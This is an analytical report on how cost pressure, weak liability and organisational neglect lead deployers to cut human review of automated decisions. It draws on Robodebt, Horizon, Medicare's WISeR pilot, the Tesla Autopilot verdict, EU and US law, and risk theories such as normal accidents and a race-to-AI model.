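When a government counts a forecast saving in its budget, it can commit the money to something else. An official who later wants more reviewers has to ask for new money and admit that the forecast was wrong.

Robodebt is the clearest case. The government put the expected savings in its May 2015 budget, more than a year before the department sent automated notices in large numbers and anyone could see how the online system performed. Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023) quotes the Royal Commission as saying that the proposal had gone through Cabinet "with remarkable speed".

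By then, going back to manual checks would have been embarrassing as well as expensive. The Royal Commissioner said the government had "heralded" the scheme "as a technological triumph" (Information Age, *Crude and cruel shameful robodebt findings laid bare*).

This forecast of savings depended on leaving out the people who might have found the errors, although forecasting savings is not improper in itself.

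#### Buying the cheapest system

The London Ambulance Service scored bids for its dispatch system on eight factors. Cost came seventh, behind factors such as the ability to do the job, resilience and flexibility. But several groups of bidders said they could meet the requirements on time, and they differed mainly in price, according to the South West Thames Regional Health Authority inquiry. Some bids were more than three times the winning bid. The inquiry thought it might have been hard to persuade the board to choose any other bid, because the rules favoured the lowest.

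The inquiry accepted that such rules may suit physical goods with similar specifications. Software is harder to judge. Buyers can compare prices more easily than promises of thorough testing, so a bidder that budgets enough for testing may just look expensive.

The service also economised on its own staff for the project. In June 1991 the project team recorded that nobody from the service was working on the project full time. A contractor and a systems manager had assessed the bids. The manager was not a computing professional and already knew that the service planned to replace him.

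#### Paying the vendor out of the savings

In the WISeR pilot, Medicare pays technology companies for refusing treatments that don't meet its rules, and they receive no such payment for approvals. According to *WISeR Model Payment Methodology*, from CMS, the agency that runs Medicare, the payment for refusing a request starts from the average that Medicare spends on that service in the region. CMS then applies a discount, a payment rate and an adjustment for quality.

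CMS has added several safeguards besides review by a clinician. Doctors can resubmit a request as often as they like. The company pays to handle each submission but can earn only one payment per patient for that service, which it forfeits if an appeal succeeds. CMS also says it will audit the companies regularly and can cut their pay for inaccurate decisions.

Under these rules, the company loses money on a wrongful refusal if the doctor persists, but it can still profit if the doctor gives up. Suppose the payment is $250 and each review costs the company $40. A wrongful refusal then costs the company an extra $40 if the doctor resubmits and succeeds, and earns it $250 if the doctor gives up. Leaving aside audits and quality adjustments, wrongful refusals are profitable on average if more than about 14 per cent of doctors give up (40 ÷ 290).

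EFF, the digital rights group that sued for the pilot's records, doubts that the clinicians' review is enough, because AI recommendations often sway reviewers. Medicare has kept human supervision in the pilot, but the clinicians review requests on behalf of the company that earns the payment, and the payment gives that company a reason to prefer refusals. How much the audits offset this incentive will depend on how many refusals CMS rereads and how it chooses them.

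#### Cutting the staff first

An organisation can go back to its old staff cheaply while it still employs them. Once they have left, it has to recruit and train replacements, which may cost more than it can recover within a year or two.

Suppose a firm saves $600,000 a year by dismissing ten reviewers, then finds that the extra errors cost it $700,000 a year. It would be $100,000 a year better off with the reviewers. But if replacing them costs $30,000 each, the firm would need three years to recover the $300,000, and a manager who has to meet an annual budget may decide not to hire replacements.

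The National Eating Disorders Association could switch off its chatbot, Tessa, in less than a day, but restoring the helpline it was closing would have taken longer. Money may not have been the main reason for closing the helpline, but the decision still limited what the charity could do when the chatbot failed.

### What organisations say about their motives and spending

Surveys suggest that saving money is the most common reason for adopting AI. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) reports that in a McKinsey survey of 1,719 people in May and June, about 80 per cent of those whose organisations used AI said it was meant to increase efficiency, for example by "reducing costs by automating workflows". The share was also 80 per cent in McKinsey's 2025 survey, according to PPC Land's *Most companies still pilot AI programs despite widespread adoption*. Efficiency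 doesn't always mean saving money, though. A hospital that uses AI to write up notes faster could give its doctors more time with patients.

Other companies adopt AI because they fear being left behind. The consultancy BCG found that only 44 per cent of chief executives in Britain and 52 per cent in the United States were confident that AI would pay off, compared with about three-quarters in India and Greater China. Western chief executives were also more likely to say they were investing to avoid falling behind or because they felt pressure. Cost cutting alone doesn't explain these investments, but a company that buys AI without a clear idea of the return may later look for savings to justify it, and reviewers' salaries are an obvious one.

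There is much less evidence about spending on oversight. Tinkoff and colleagues found that 28 per cent of respondents' organisations spent more than a tenth of their technology budget on AI, and that a fifth had limited their use of AI because of its running costs. The most successful users of AI were more likely to have decided when a person needs to check a model's output, which is some evidence against the idea that careful checking and profit conflict. But the survey doesn't report what this checking costs, and no other survey seems to either. Without that figure, nobody can tell whether spending on review has kept pace with the number of automated decisions.

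More than 70 per cent of the respondents who use AI in their own jobs were executives or senior managers. They may not know how long a reviewer spends on each case, and would have little reason to disclose a time as short as fourteen seconds.

Job cuts are a very rough substitute for the missing figure. Tinkoff and colleagues report that 14 per cent of respondents at organisations using AI said it had contributed to a smaller workforce over the past year, compared with the 32 per cent who had expected this the year before. For the coming year, 39 per cent expect a smaller workforce. The substitute is rough because employees who lose their jobs to AI may never have supervised anything, and an organisation can reduce supervision without dismissing anyone by giving its reviewers more cases.

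Staff cuts in customer service can reduce supervision. Gartner surveyed 321 heads of customer service in autumn 2025 and found that only 31 per cent had made or planned layoffs because of AI up to early 2027. But 63 per cent were letting frontline numbers fall by not replacing people who left, and 85 per cent were giving the remaining staff new responsibilities. If frontline staff used to check the answers customers receive, there are now fewer people to do it, and they have less time. Gartner may still be right that this redesign of work moves people to more valuable tasks.

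### When the savings don't last

Errors cost deployers money too, and Robodebt cost the Australian government a great deal, but the bills came years later and the officials who had promised the savings did not have to pay them. On top of the refunds, the Royal Commission alone had a budget of about A$30 million, according to *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024) by APRA, Australia's financial regulator. If officials had expected costs like these in 2015, their *k* would have been higher and proper review might have looked cheap.

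The objection is much stronger for errors in the person's favour. If a program wrongly pays out $5,000, the deployer bears the entire loss, so in the original example a $40 review is worth $200 to it. A deployer trying to cut costs will therefore keep checking for wrongful payments but stop checking for wrongful refusals. CVS, for example, worried that a model was approving too many requests. Cost cutting can leave an organisation with plenty of supervision, nearly all of it directed at errors that lose the organisation money.

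A second reply is that the savings can pay for a wider service. National Technology News' *50% of firms will rehire staff laid off due to AI* reports Gartner's finding that the number of customer service workers has stayed steady while they support more customers. An agency could likewise use automation to clear a backlog of people waiting for help, who might have been hurt more by the delay than by a few wrong decisions.

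In the example, each dollar of review prevents five dollars of harm, so cutting review to fund a wider service makes sense only if that service does more than five dollars of good per dollar. Some spending might do that much good, such as a cheap vaccine. But the people who gain are usually not the people whose claims the program wrongly refused. The agency also has to spend the savings that way, whereas Robodebt's planners had promised to reduce public spending.

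Surveys also suggest that employers reverse cuts that go badly. Careerminds, a company that helps dismissed workers find new jobs, polled 600 human resources staff who had made layoffs in the previous year. HRD's *Businesses rush to rehire staff after regretted AI-driven cuts* reports that among organisations whose layoffs were due to AI, 35.6 per cent had already rehired for more than half of the roles they cut, and another 32.7 per cent for between a quarter and a half. A study by Orgvue, described by Fair Play Talks, found that only 32 per cent of organisations had to bring staff back after such layoffs. The surveys evidently measured different things, and Careerminds is not a neutral source because its business comes from layoffs.

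Gartner (2026) predicted in February that half of the companies that attributed staff cuts to AI would rehire people for similar work by 2027, under different job titles. Kathy Ross, a Gartner analyst, said that wider economic conditions had influenced most of the recent cuts, so some of the staff that companies said AI had replaced would probably have lost their jobs anyway.

Rehiring may not restore the lost supervision. According to TechSpot, the research company Forrester expects most companies to use rehiring to move work to cheaper labour abroad. A company could fill the same number of posts and still catch fewer mistakes if the new staff have less experience or less authority to overrule the software.

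Employers probably rehire most readily where their own customers notice the errors and can leave, because *k* is already fairly high there. People who depend on a government agency can't put the same pressure on it. Australia did eventually hire more people after Robodebt. Bill Shorten, the minister for government services, said the government had created thousands of permanent public service jobs, according to InDaily Queensland's *Government follows robodebt report in full, meaning more humans at Centrelink* (2023). By then the scheme had been over for four years, and a different party was in power.

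## Whether liability and regulation make organisations pay for the harm

The cost argument assumes that deployers pay for only a small part of the harm. If courts made them pay for all of it, many would save money by keeping their reviewers, whether or not they cared about the people affected.

A good deal therefore depends on whether deployers have actually paid. These are five of the largest outcomes so far:

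| Case | Sum | Time from harm to payment | Who pays | Saving sought |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robodebt, first settlement | A$112 million in interest, on top of refunds | 3 to 7 years | Australian government | A$1.7 billion over five years, mostly from Robodebt |
| Robodebt, second settlement | A$475 million | 7 to 12 years, longer for some | Australian government | As above |
| Bauserman (Michigan's MiDAS) | $20 million | 8 to 10 years | State of Michigan | Not known |
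| Horizon redress to September 2026 | About £1,731 million | Up to 27 years, with claims still open | British government | Not known |
| Benavides v. Tesla | $243 million | Unpaid after more than 7 years | Tesla, if it loses its appeal | Not known |

### How much of the harm the payments cover

Australia's first settlement was mostly refunds. The government agreed in November 2020 to repay A$751 million and add A$112 million in interest, according to The Conversation. The interest averages less than A$300 for each of the roughly 381,000 people who got refunds. A refund by itself is a weak deterrent, because an organisation that only has to return what it took loses nothing by taking it.

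The second settlement compensates people for the harm itself. Lawyers reopened the case in 2024, after the Royal Commission published its findings, and the Federal Court approved the new settlement on 23 June 2026. Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement* says the lawyers expect to make fixed payments between October 2026 and March 2027. People who asked for an individual assessment will wait until at least mid-2028, which could be 13 years after the department first billed them.

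Delay makes a penalty smaller in the eyes of whoever is deciding. Roughly,

deterrent today = chance of having to pay × sum ÷ (1 + *r*)^years,

where *r* is the rate at which the decision-maker discounts future costs. At 5 per cent a year, A$475 million due in 2026 looked like about A$278 million in 2015. An official who saw one chance in four of ever paying it would have counted it as about A$70 million, against promised savings of A$1.7 billion. Few officials do this sum, and most will have changed jobs before the bill arrives.

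In Michigan, the settlement covered claimants' losses in full but reached few of the people affected. Members of the class action get more than 100 per cent of their losses, their lawyer told Bridge Michigan (*Michigan judge approves $20 million settlement for jobless claimants*). About 3,000 people share the money, according to Carr's *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled* (2024). But MIRS's *Judge Gives Final OK To UIA Fraud Lawsuit Settlement* (2024) reports that the agency first estimated that its automated fraud findings had affected more than 40,000.

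The gap is partly due to a 2019 ruling by the state's Supreme Court, which reduced the number of people who could claim (State of Michigan's *Settlement of civil rights class action alleging false accusations of unemployment fraud* (2022)). Claimants had to have notified the state within six months of losing their money. Many others got refunds through the state's own review, but a refund doesn't compensate for further harm such as bankruptcy.

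Redress has been most generous in the Horizon case. The Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *New action on redress for postmasters affected by Post Office scandals* gives a total of about £1,731 million for more than 14,000 claimants, or around £124,000 each. Horizon also shows that early claims can be a poor guide to eventual liability. The largest scheme had received 2,417 eligible claims by March 2021 and 14,609 by July 2026, according to the UK government's *Post Office Horizon financial redress data as of 31 July 2026* (2026), so an estimate based on the 2021 figure would have missed about five-sixths of the claims.

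### Who bears the cost

In the first four rows of the table, taxpayers paid, including some who were victims of the same system. The people who chose or defended the system didn't pay, and neither did any shareholder. Michigan's legislature set aside the $20 million. In Britain, taxpayers have also paid for the Post Office's side of the dispute, including the £100 million it spent defending the subpostmasters' group lawsuit, according to Computer Weekly's *Fujitsu UK pays staff bonuses*.

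Fujitsu, which supplied Horizon, accepts that it has a "moral obligation" to contribute to compensation for subpostmasters. As of July 2026 it had not yet compensated them directly, and the government was still letting it bid for some contracts (LBC's *Fujitsu allowed to bid for Government contracts despite Horizon fallout*). It was still discussing its contribution with the government.

Fines have the same weakness when a public body pays them. In 2021 the Dutch data protection authority fined the tax administration €2.75 million for its discriminatory handling of childcare benefit data, which moved money from one part of the Dutch state to another.

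Paying settlements from the responsible department's own budget would bring the cost closer to the people who made the decision. It could also leave the department with fewer staff to help later claimants. Politicians may fear an inquiry or an election more than a settlement, and the Dutch government did resign. But political penalties fall on whoever is in office when the scandal breaks, and in Australia and Michigan a different party was in power by the time the settlements were paid.

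#### The Tesla verdict

The Tesla case is a better test of liability because a private company would pay. In April 2019, a driver using Autopilot in Florida dropped his phone, bent to look for it and hit two people standing beside a parked car. Naibel Benavides Leon died and Dillon Angulo survived. Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026) reports that a jury found Tesla 33 per cent responsible and awarded $19.5 million to Benavides Leon's estate, $23.1 million to Angulo and $200 million in punitive damages.

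The total is about 5.7 times the $42.6 million that Tesla owes in compensation. That looks excessive for one crash, but most people whom a product injures never win a case. For the company to pay the right amount on average,

award per winner = harm to each victim ÷ share of victims who win.

Total damages of 5.7 times compensation would be about right if 18 per cent of comparable victims won. The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia want the punitive part cut to three times compensation if the verdict stands at all, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. The total would then be four times compensation, which would be right if a quarter of victims won. Nobody knows the real share, though dozens of similar cases are before the courts.

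Tesla had turned down an offer to settle for $60 million, according to Electrek's *Tesla has to pay historical $243 million judgement over Autopilot crash* (2026). It may have expected a much smaller verdict or wanted to avoid encouraging other plaintiffs. The trial judge upheld the $243 million verdict in February 2026. On 9 November Tesla was still asking a federal appeals court to throw it out, arguing that the driver's recklessness, not a defect in the car, caused the crash (Curley, *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict*, 2026).

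### Laws that require a person in the decision

A legislature doesn't have to wait for an injury and then put a price on it. It can require human review from the start.

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based "solely" on automated processing that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Such decisions are allowed if the person explicitly consents, if the decision is necessary for a contract with them, or if a law authorises it with suitable safeguards. In the first two cases, the organisation must still let the person put their side, contest the decision and have a human step in. Regulators can fine a company up to €20 million or 4 per cent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, for a breach.

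Article 22 of the GDPR covers decisions made by simple arithmetic as well as by AI, so it suits the kinds of systems in this record. But it applies only to decisions based solely on automated processing, so an organisation can try to avoid it by having an employee approve every decision.

A German woman was refused a loan after SCHUFA, a credit agency, gave the lender a poor score for her. When she asked how it had calculated the score, SCHUFA gave her only general information and argued that the lender had made the decision. In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, she would have had no effective protection, because SCHUFA could deny making any decision and the lender didn't know how the score was calculated.

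The ruling puts a legal duty on the developer of a score, even when someone else issues the refusal. It comes close to the definition of agency used in this report. But the court did not set a threshold for "strongly". A lender that rejects 99 per cent of people with low scores presumably qualifies, but one that rejects 70 per cent might not.

Britain kept Article 22 when it left the EU and loosened it in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. The general restriction now applies mainly to decisions that use sensitive data, such as health or ethnicity. For other significant decisions, an organisation can rely on a program alone if it tells people about the decision and lets them make representations, contest it and obtain human intervention. The Act also specifies that human involvement must be "meaningful", which is clearer than the old wording.

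Under the British change, organisations largely review the cases where someone complains instead of every case. If 5 per cent of 100,000 people complain and each review costs £40, the organisation would spend £200,000 instead of £4 million. The saving is sensible if the people who receive wrong decisions are the ones who complain. But few Medicare patients appealed their denials, although nearly all the appeals succeeded.

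#### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act goes furthest in specifying what a supervisor needs. For "high-risk" systems, which include many used in hiring, credit and public benefits, the developer must design the system so that supervisors can understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, override the system and stop it. The deployer must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The deployer's duty covers the supervisor's skill and power, and the developer's duties cover much of the information the supervisor needs. The Act doesn't set a minimum time per case or forbid managers to penalise staff who overrule the system, although a regulator could interpret "support" as requiring both protections.

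Companies that break these duties face fines of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover. Each member state decides to what extent its own public bodies can be fined. The Act generally doesn't cover software that only follows rules people wrote, so it probably wouldn't cover a European version of Robodebt, and regulators would have to rely on the GDPR instead.

None of these high-risk duties is in force yet. The EU had planned to apply most of them from August 2026, but it postponed them to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products such as medical devices. Technical standards weren't ready, so companies could fairly complain that they didn't know exactly how to comply. But the delay means that for more than a year the Act won't give deployers a financial reason to pay for review. Even once the duties apply, governments may still approve systems on the promise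 of oversight nobody can perform, as Green objects, unless regulators check what the reviewers catch.

#### American state laws

Since January 2025, California has barred health insurers from refusing care as medically unnecessary unless a doctor or other qualified professional makes the decision. An insurer's algorithm must also take account of the patient's own records and can't rely only on data about a group. This is meant to stop insurers from treating a group's average as a limit on each patient's care. But federal rules override state ones for Medicare Advantage, so the law wouldn't protect the patients in the nH Predict lawsuit.

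A 2021 Colorado law bars insurers from using algorithms or outside data that discriminate unfairly by race, sex and other traits, and the state's regulator can require insurers to test for such discrimination. These tests could reveal a bias that no doctor reading one file at a time would notice.

California has also had a law since September 2026 against dismissing workers on the basis of AI alone. It has the same weakness as Article 22, because an employer can add a human review that is only symbolic, as Uber did for its drivers.

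### Claims for defective software

The EU planned two new laws to help injured people sue, but in 2025 the European Commission dropped one of them, the AI Liability Directive, after member states and the parliament failed to agree on it. The directive would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems. In some cases, courts could also have presumed that a company's fault had caused the AI's harmful output.

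The new Product Liability Directive covers products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026, and it treats software, including AI, as a product. An injured person must prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless. A court can order the company to disclose evidence and can presume a defect if the company refuses. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the court can also presume a defect or causal link that the claimant has shown to be likely. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) points out that courts consider a product's ability to keep learning after sale when they judge whether it is defective.

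This is nearly the reverse of the subpostmasters' position. But the directive wouldn't have helped them with a false shortfall, because it covers only death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to property or data. Someone with a wrong debt or a refused benefit has to sue under other laws. The directive also puts liability mainly on the manufacturer, so a deployer that buys a sound system and then dismisses the people who checked it faces little liability under the directive.

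### Whether liability deters useful systems

Businesses argue that heavy liability will keep safer products off the market. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), which supports Tesla's appeal, makes the case in detail. The plaintiffs said that the car should have had three things:

- a block on using Autopilot on that kind of road
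- a camera to check that the driver was watching
- automatic braking for hazards outside the lane

According to the brief, none of these was standard in 2019, and the third would have made cars brake for dangers that weren't there. The driver was also pressing the accelerator, which overrode the car's safeguards. The brief argues that Tesla is therefore being punished for offering one safety feature without adding others, and that manufacturers will respond by offering none.

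The argument about braking is reasonable. The other two are weaker, because General Motors had been selling a driver assistance system since 2017 that had a driver-facing camera and worked only on mapped motorways. Those features wouldn't necessarily have prevented the crash, since people also drop their phones in cars without Autopilot. The verdict makes most sense if the driver took his eyes off the road because he trusted the system.

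An association of plaintiffs' lawyers replies that liability encourages innovation by rewarding safer products (Curley, 2026, *Plaintiffs Bar Says $243M Tesla Verdict Doesn't Hurt Innovation*). Both sides have an interest in the dispute, because the Chamber represents companies that get sued and the lawyers earn their living by suing them.

Full liability probably puts a safer system at a disadvantage only if its operator has to pay much more per injury than human drivers do. Suppose human drivers would injure 100 people over a certain distance and robotaxis would injure 30. If each injury costs whoever is liable $100,000, the human drivers and their insurers pay $10 million and the robotaxi company pays $3 million. The company loses that advantage only if courts make it pay more than 3.3 times as much per injury as a human driver. One very large punitive award could do that to a small company,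 but ordinary compensation wouldn't.

Uncertainty can also deter companies. Blycha and colleagues argue that strict liability for AI agents could impede their use if deployers have no practical way to manage or insure the risk. They propose a legal register of AI agents as part of the solution, so they have an interest in stressing the problem, but a firm that can't buy insurance may well stay out of the market. Sometimes that is the right result, because if nobody will insure an agent that pays benefits or orders medicine, it may not be ready for use.

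### Whether it comes too late

*The accountability vacuum* (Medsker and Virmani, 2026) argues that the Air Canada case worked because the harm was discrete, the victim was identifiable, the cause was simple and a suitable tribunal was available, and that these conditions rarely occur together. The Robodebt and Michigan cases suggest that this is too pessimistic, since a class action can combine thousands of claims when one program has made the same mistake in all of them. Combining claims is harder when each person's harm is different, as with chatbots or care hours.

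Public authorities can also sue before a particular victim comes forward. Blycha and colleagues report that on 16 November 2026 California sued OpenAI, alleging that it had endangered the public by developing and testing highly capable models without adequate safeguards. If California wins, a developer could be liable for creating a risk as well as for injuries traced to it.

Lawsuits may do more by exposing a system than by making anyone pay. The suit against Michigan began in 2015, the year the agency said it had stopped making fraud findings automatically. The settlement money went out more than eight years later. Australians filed the first Robodebt class action in November 2019, the month the government stopped raising debts solely from averages. The timing doesn't prove that the suits caused these changes, and in Australia the Solicitor-General's advice clearly mattered too. But an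 organisation that expects a court to make it hand over its records has a reason to check its system now, even if any payment is ten years away.

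## How organisations come to neglect known risks

A deployer that expects to pay for every injury will still drop its reviewers if it believes that injuries hardly ever happen. The argument's fourth premise is that deployers neglect risk by not looking for it, underrating it or going ahead despite a warning. The cases already described include all three:

| Form of neglect | Case | Warning or gap | Response |
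|---|---|---|---|
| Not looking | Therac-25 | The first safety analysis left out the software | AECL relied on software in place of many hardware interlocks |
| Not looking | Uber's test car | The design did not allow for jaywalking pedestrians | Uber tested on public roads and cut the crew from two to one |
| Underrating | St George's | An internal review noticed the rules on names and birthplaces | The vice-dean said they made only a marginal difference |
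| Underrating | Boeing 737 MAX | A test pilot took over ten seconds to respond, when Boeing had assumed about four | Boeing changed neither the design nor the training |
| Going ahead | London Ambulance Service | The system had 81 known faults | Managers switched to the full design and removed the paper back-up |
| Going ahead | Robodebt | Government lawyers advised in 2014 that averaging might be unlawful | The Cabinet proposal did not mention averaging |
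| Going ahead | Dutch childcare benefits | An in-house lawyer reported in 2017 that the department was acting unlawfully | The policy did not change |

Some cases could fit more than one row. If Boeing concealed information, as the House committee alleged, it went ahead despite a warning. Robodebt's planners also failed to look, because they never properly evaluated their pilot schemes.

A rule requiring companies to test their software might have helped with the Therac-25, but it would have done little about Robodebt, because lawyers had already found the problem.

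### What a wrong estimate costs

In the benefits example, a review costs $40 and corrects 80 per cent of errors, and each error does $5,000 of harm. Suppose the deployer bears half of that harm. At the true error rate of 5 per cent, a review is worth

0.05 × 0.8 × 0.5 × $5,000 = $100

to the deployer, so it should keep its reviewers. If it believes that the error rate is 1 per cent, the review seems to be worth only $20 and the deployer drops it. Any estimate below 2 per cent has the same effect.

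Over 100,000 cases, this deployer saves $4 million on reviewers but pays $10 million for the extra errors, so its mistake loses it $6 million. Other people bear a further $10 million of harm. By contrast, the deployer that bore only a tenth of the harm gained $2 million by dropping its reviews. When neglect hurts the organisation responsible, as it can, an honest audit would be in that organisation's interest.

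But a deployer that bears little of the harm has little reason to look for it. If it bears a tenth of the harm, a review is worth only $20 to it, even at the true error rate. An audit that revealed the true rate would not change its decision, so it has no financial reason to pay for one. It may even prefer not to know, since a document showing that it knew about the errors could help a claimant in court. Some apparent carelessness may therefore occur because it costs the deployer little.

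### Normal accidents

After the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power station, the sociologist Charles Perrow developed the theory that some systems will have serious accidents however hard people try to prevent them. In *Normal Accidents*, Perrow (1999) attributes these accidents to a combination of two features. Interactive complexity means parts of the system can affect one another in ways nobody planned or can quickly understand. Tight coupling means trouble in one part spreads to others before anyone can contain it.

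Perrow expects the worst accidents in systems that are both complex and tightly coupled. A dam is tightly coupled, but its parts interact in fairly simple ways. He notes that a university is complex but loosely coupled, because it can find a substitute for an absent teacher or reverse a mistaken decision.

The London ambulance system was complex and left little time to correct mistakes, so one wrong vehicle location could set off a chain of other errors. Robodebt relied on a simple calculation, dividing a year's income by 26, and the department had years in which to stop.

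Perrow's theory of normal accidents conflicts in some ways with the premise that organisations neglect known risks. In a true normal accident, the signals look like warnings only in retrospect, so it would be unfair to say that managers ignored them. The theory also predicts that extra safeguards can backfire by making a system more complex. *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Dulac, Marais and Leveson, 2011) gives the example of an experimental reactor in Michigan, where part of the core melted in 1966 after a piece of metal that engineers had added for safety broke off and blocked the coolant.

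Dulac and colleagues accept that back-ups can cause trouble, but think Perrow is too pessimistic because he considers no other engineering remedy. Engineers can also simplify a system or loosen its connections. Air traffic controllers keep aircraft far enough apart to leave time to correct a mistake. Paper records gave London's ambulance service some of this slack until managers removed them.

### Normalisation of deviance

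The space shuttle Challenger broke up shortly after launch in January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Rubber seals called O-rings had failed in one of its booster rockets on a cold morning. NASA had known about damage to the seals for years. After engineers added a heat-resistant putty and the shuttle kept returning from its flights, the agency came to see the problem as an acceptable risk, according to Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*.

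Diane Vaughan, a sociologist who studied the launch decision, calls this process the normalisation of deviance. People depart slightly from a safety standard, nothing bad happens, and the departure becomes the new standard. Times Higher Education quotes her as saying that what she had taken for rule violations by NASA's managers were "actions completely consistent with NASA rules".

A run of successes is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. If every shuttle flight had a 2 per cent chance of disaster, the chance of 24 safe flights in a row, the number flown before the Challenger disaster, would be 0.98^24, or about 62 per cent. Managers who had seen only successes could easily have been running a risk that no airline would accept.

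NASA repeated the pattern with the shuttle Columbia, which broke up in 2003 after a piece of foam struck its wing during launch. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *History As Cause* (2003) found that foam may have come off on every mission. Days after the accident, the programme's manager doubted that foam was the cause and said, "We were comfortable with it."

If Vaughan is right, investigators should find warnings on file that staff discussed openly and settled by the usual procedure, and punishing rule-breakers would achieve little. Boeing's slow test result fits this account if, as AirlineGeeks reported, the regulator's rules did not require the company to disclose it, but not if the company deliberately concealed it.

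### Drift towards the boundary

Rasmussen (1997), in *Risk management in a dynamic society*, explains why such departures usually make work more dangerous. People have some freedom in how they do their jobs, but there are limits on cost, effort and safety. The organisation fails if the work costs too much, the staff can't cope if it takes too much effort, and the work becomes unsafe if they cross the third limit.

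Managers push for lower costs, and staff look for easier ways to do things. Both pressures move the work away from the limits of what the organisation can afford and how much staff can do, and towards the limit of what is safe. A safety campaign counters these pressures only while it lasts.

Having several safeguards can hide this movement. Suppose two independent checks each catch 90 per cent of errors, so that 1 error in 100 gets past both. If the first check becomes so hurried that it catches only half, 5 in 100 get through. The people doing the first check may not notice the increase, because their colleagues still catch most of what they miss.

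Rasmussen's example is the Herald of Free Enterprise, a ferry that capsized outside the Belgian port of Zeebrugge in 1987, killing 193 people. Separate groups had made decisions about the ship's design, cargo, passenger numbers, timetable and docking procedure. Each was trying to keep costs down, and none could see how its choices combined with the others'.

Uber's test car fits this account well. Uber had some reason for each change it made to the braking and the crew, but together the changes left one person as the remaining safeguard.

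Rasmussen predicts that supervision will weaken under cost pressure even if nobody decides to weaken it. He also warns that people tend to use up any extra safety margin. His preferred remedy is to show people where the boundary of safe operation is and let them practise near it. A benefits office that tests its reviewers with known errors could do this by telling them how many they missed.

Robodebt fits none of these theories well. Its checks disappeared within months, and drift and habit don't explain why two officials intentionally misled other people in government.

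### Applying the lessons to AI

*Unsafe at any AUC* argues that the conditions behind older disasters are widespread in the technology industry. Companies reward staff for releases and growth, while safety reviewers have no veto. Findings about harm go through lawyers and publicists. Developers treat a good benchmark score as proof of safety, although a benchmark tests a model and can't show how people will use it. When something goes wrong, users and reviewers can be blamed for failures they had little power to prevent.

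Silicon Valley Bank's risk department found in a test that a rise in interest rates would hurt the bank, and responded by changing assumptions in its risk model. About two and a half years later, after rates had risen, the bank sold bonds at a loss and a run by depositors destroyed it. An AI company could make the same mistake by rewriting a safety test that a new model had failed.

Appointing an official critic may not help much. The paper cites experiments in which a devil's advocate had limited effect when the dissent wasn't sincere or the rest of the team saw it as a formality. A critic needs independence, information, protection from retaliation and some influence over the decision.

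The paper finds a more promising model in how large internet companies keep their services running. Managers agree in advance on an "error budget" of allowed downtime. A service that aims to work 99.9 per cent of the time can be down for about 43 minutes in a 30-day month. Once it has used up those minutes, engineers can delay new features without arguing the case again. Leaders can usually still override the limit, but the system discourages them from doing so.

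This works partly because customers notice when a website is down, so reliability is in the company's long-term interest. Wrongly refused benefits are much less visible. The paper concludes that where safety conflicts with a company's interests, outside forces such as regulation have to impose the commitment.

Its account of how AI companies neglect risk is plausible, but it rests largely on well-known examples. It doesn't measure how common these conditions are, or whether companies that have them do more harm than companies that don't.

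### A model of the race to build AI

Competition can lead a developer to take a risk that it fully understands. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) uses a simple mathematical model to show how this happens.

In one model, several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability between 0 and *μ*, with all values equally likely, and chooses a level of precaution, *p*, from 0 (none) to 1 (complete). The team with the highest capability minus *p* wins, so precautions always slow a team down. The winner's AI succeeds with probability *p* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *p*.

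Each team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − *m*, where *m* is the enmity between teams. At *m* = 1, a team thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are *n* teams, and none of them knows how capable anyone is, including itself. If one team cuts its precautions by a tiny amount, two things change:

- Its chance of winning goes up by that amount divided by *μ*. Winning instead of a rival is worth *p* × *m* to it.
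- It had a 1/*n* chance of winning anyway, and in that case a disaster is now more likely by the same tiny amount.

The teams stop cutting when the gain equals the loss, which happens when *p* × *m* ÷ *μ* = 1 ÷ *n*. Therefore

*p* = *μ* ÷ (*m* × *n*),

or 1 if the formula gives more than 1.

With *μ* = 1 and maximum enmity, two teams each choose *p* = 0.5, and the chance of disaster is 50 per cent. With five teams it is 80 per cent. If enmity falls by half, the risk with five teams drops to 60 per cent, and if there are only two teams, both take full precautions.

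If the two hostile teams know each other's capabilities, the average risk of disaster rises from 50 to 67 per cent. The leader then sets its level of precaution at its lead divided by *m*, so it takes full precautions only if it is far ahead. With a lead of 0.3 and maximum enmity, it accepts a 70 per cent chance of disaster.

The teams in this model cut precautions because each fears that a rival will win. They know the risk exactly, and none gains by shifting the harm of a disaster onto others, because a disaster is the worst outcome for everyone.

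The percentages aren't forecasts, since nobody can measure *μ* or *m* for real companies. The model also leaves out regulators, customers who avoid unsafe products, and precautions that don't slow a company down. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge other simplifications, such as giving every team the same enmity and ignoring how the race unfolds over time. Most deployers in this record, such as Michigan's unemployment agency, weren't racing a competitor, though Boeing was.

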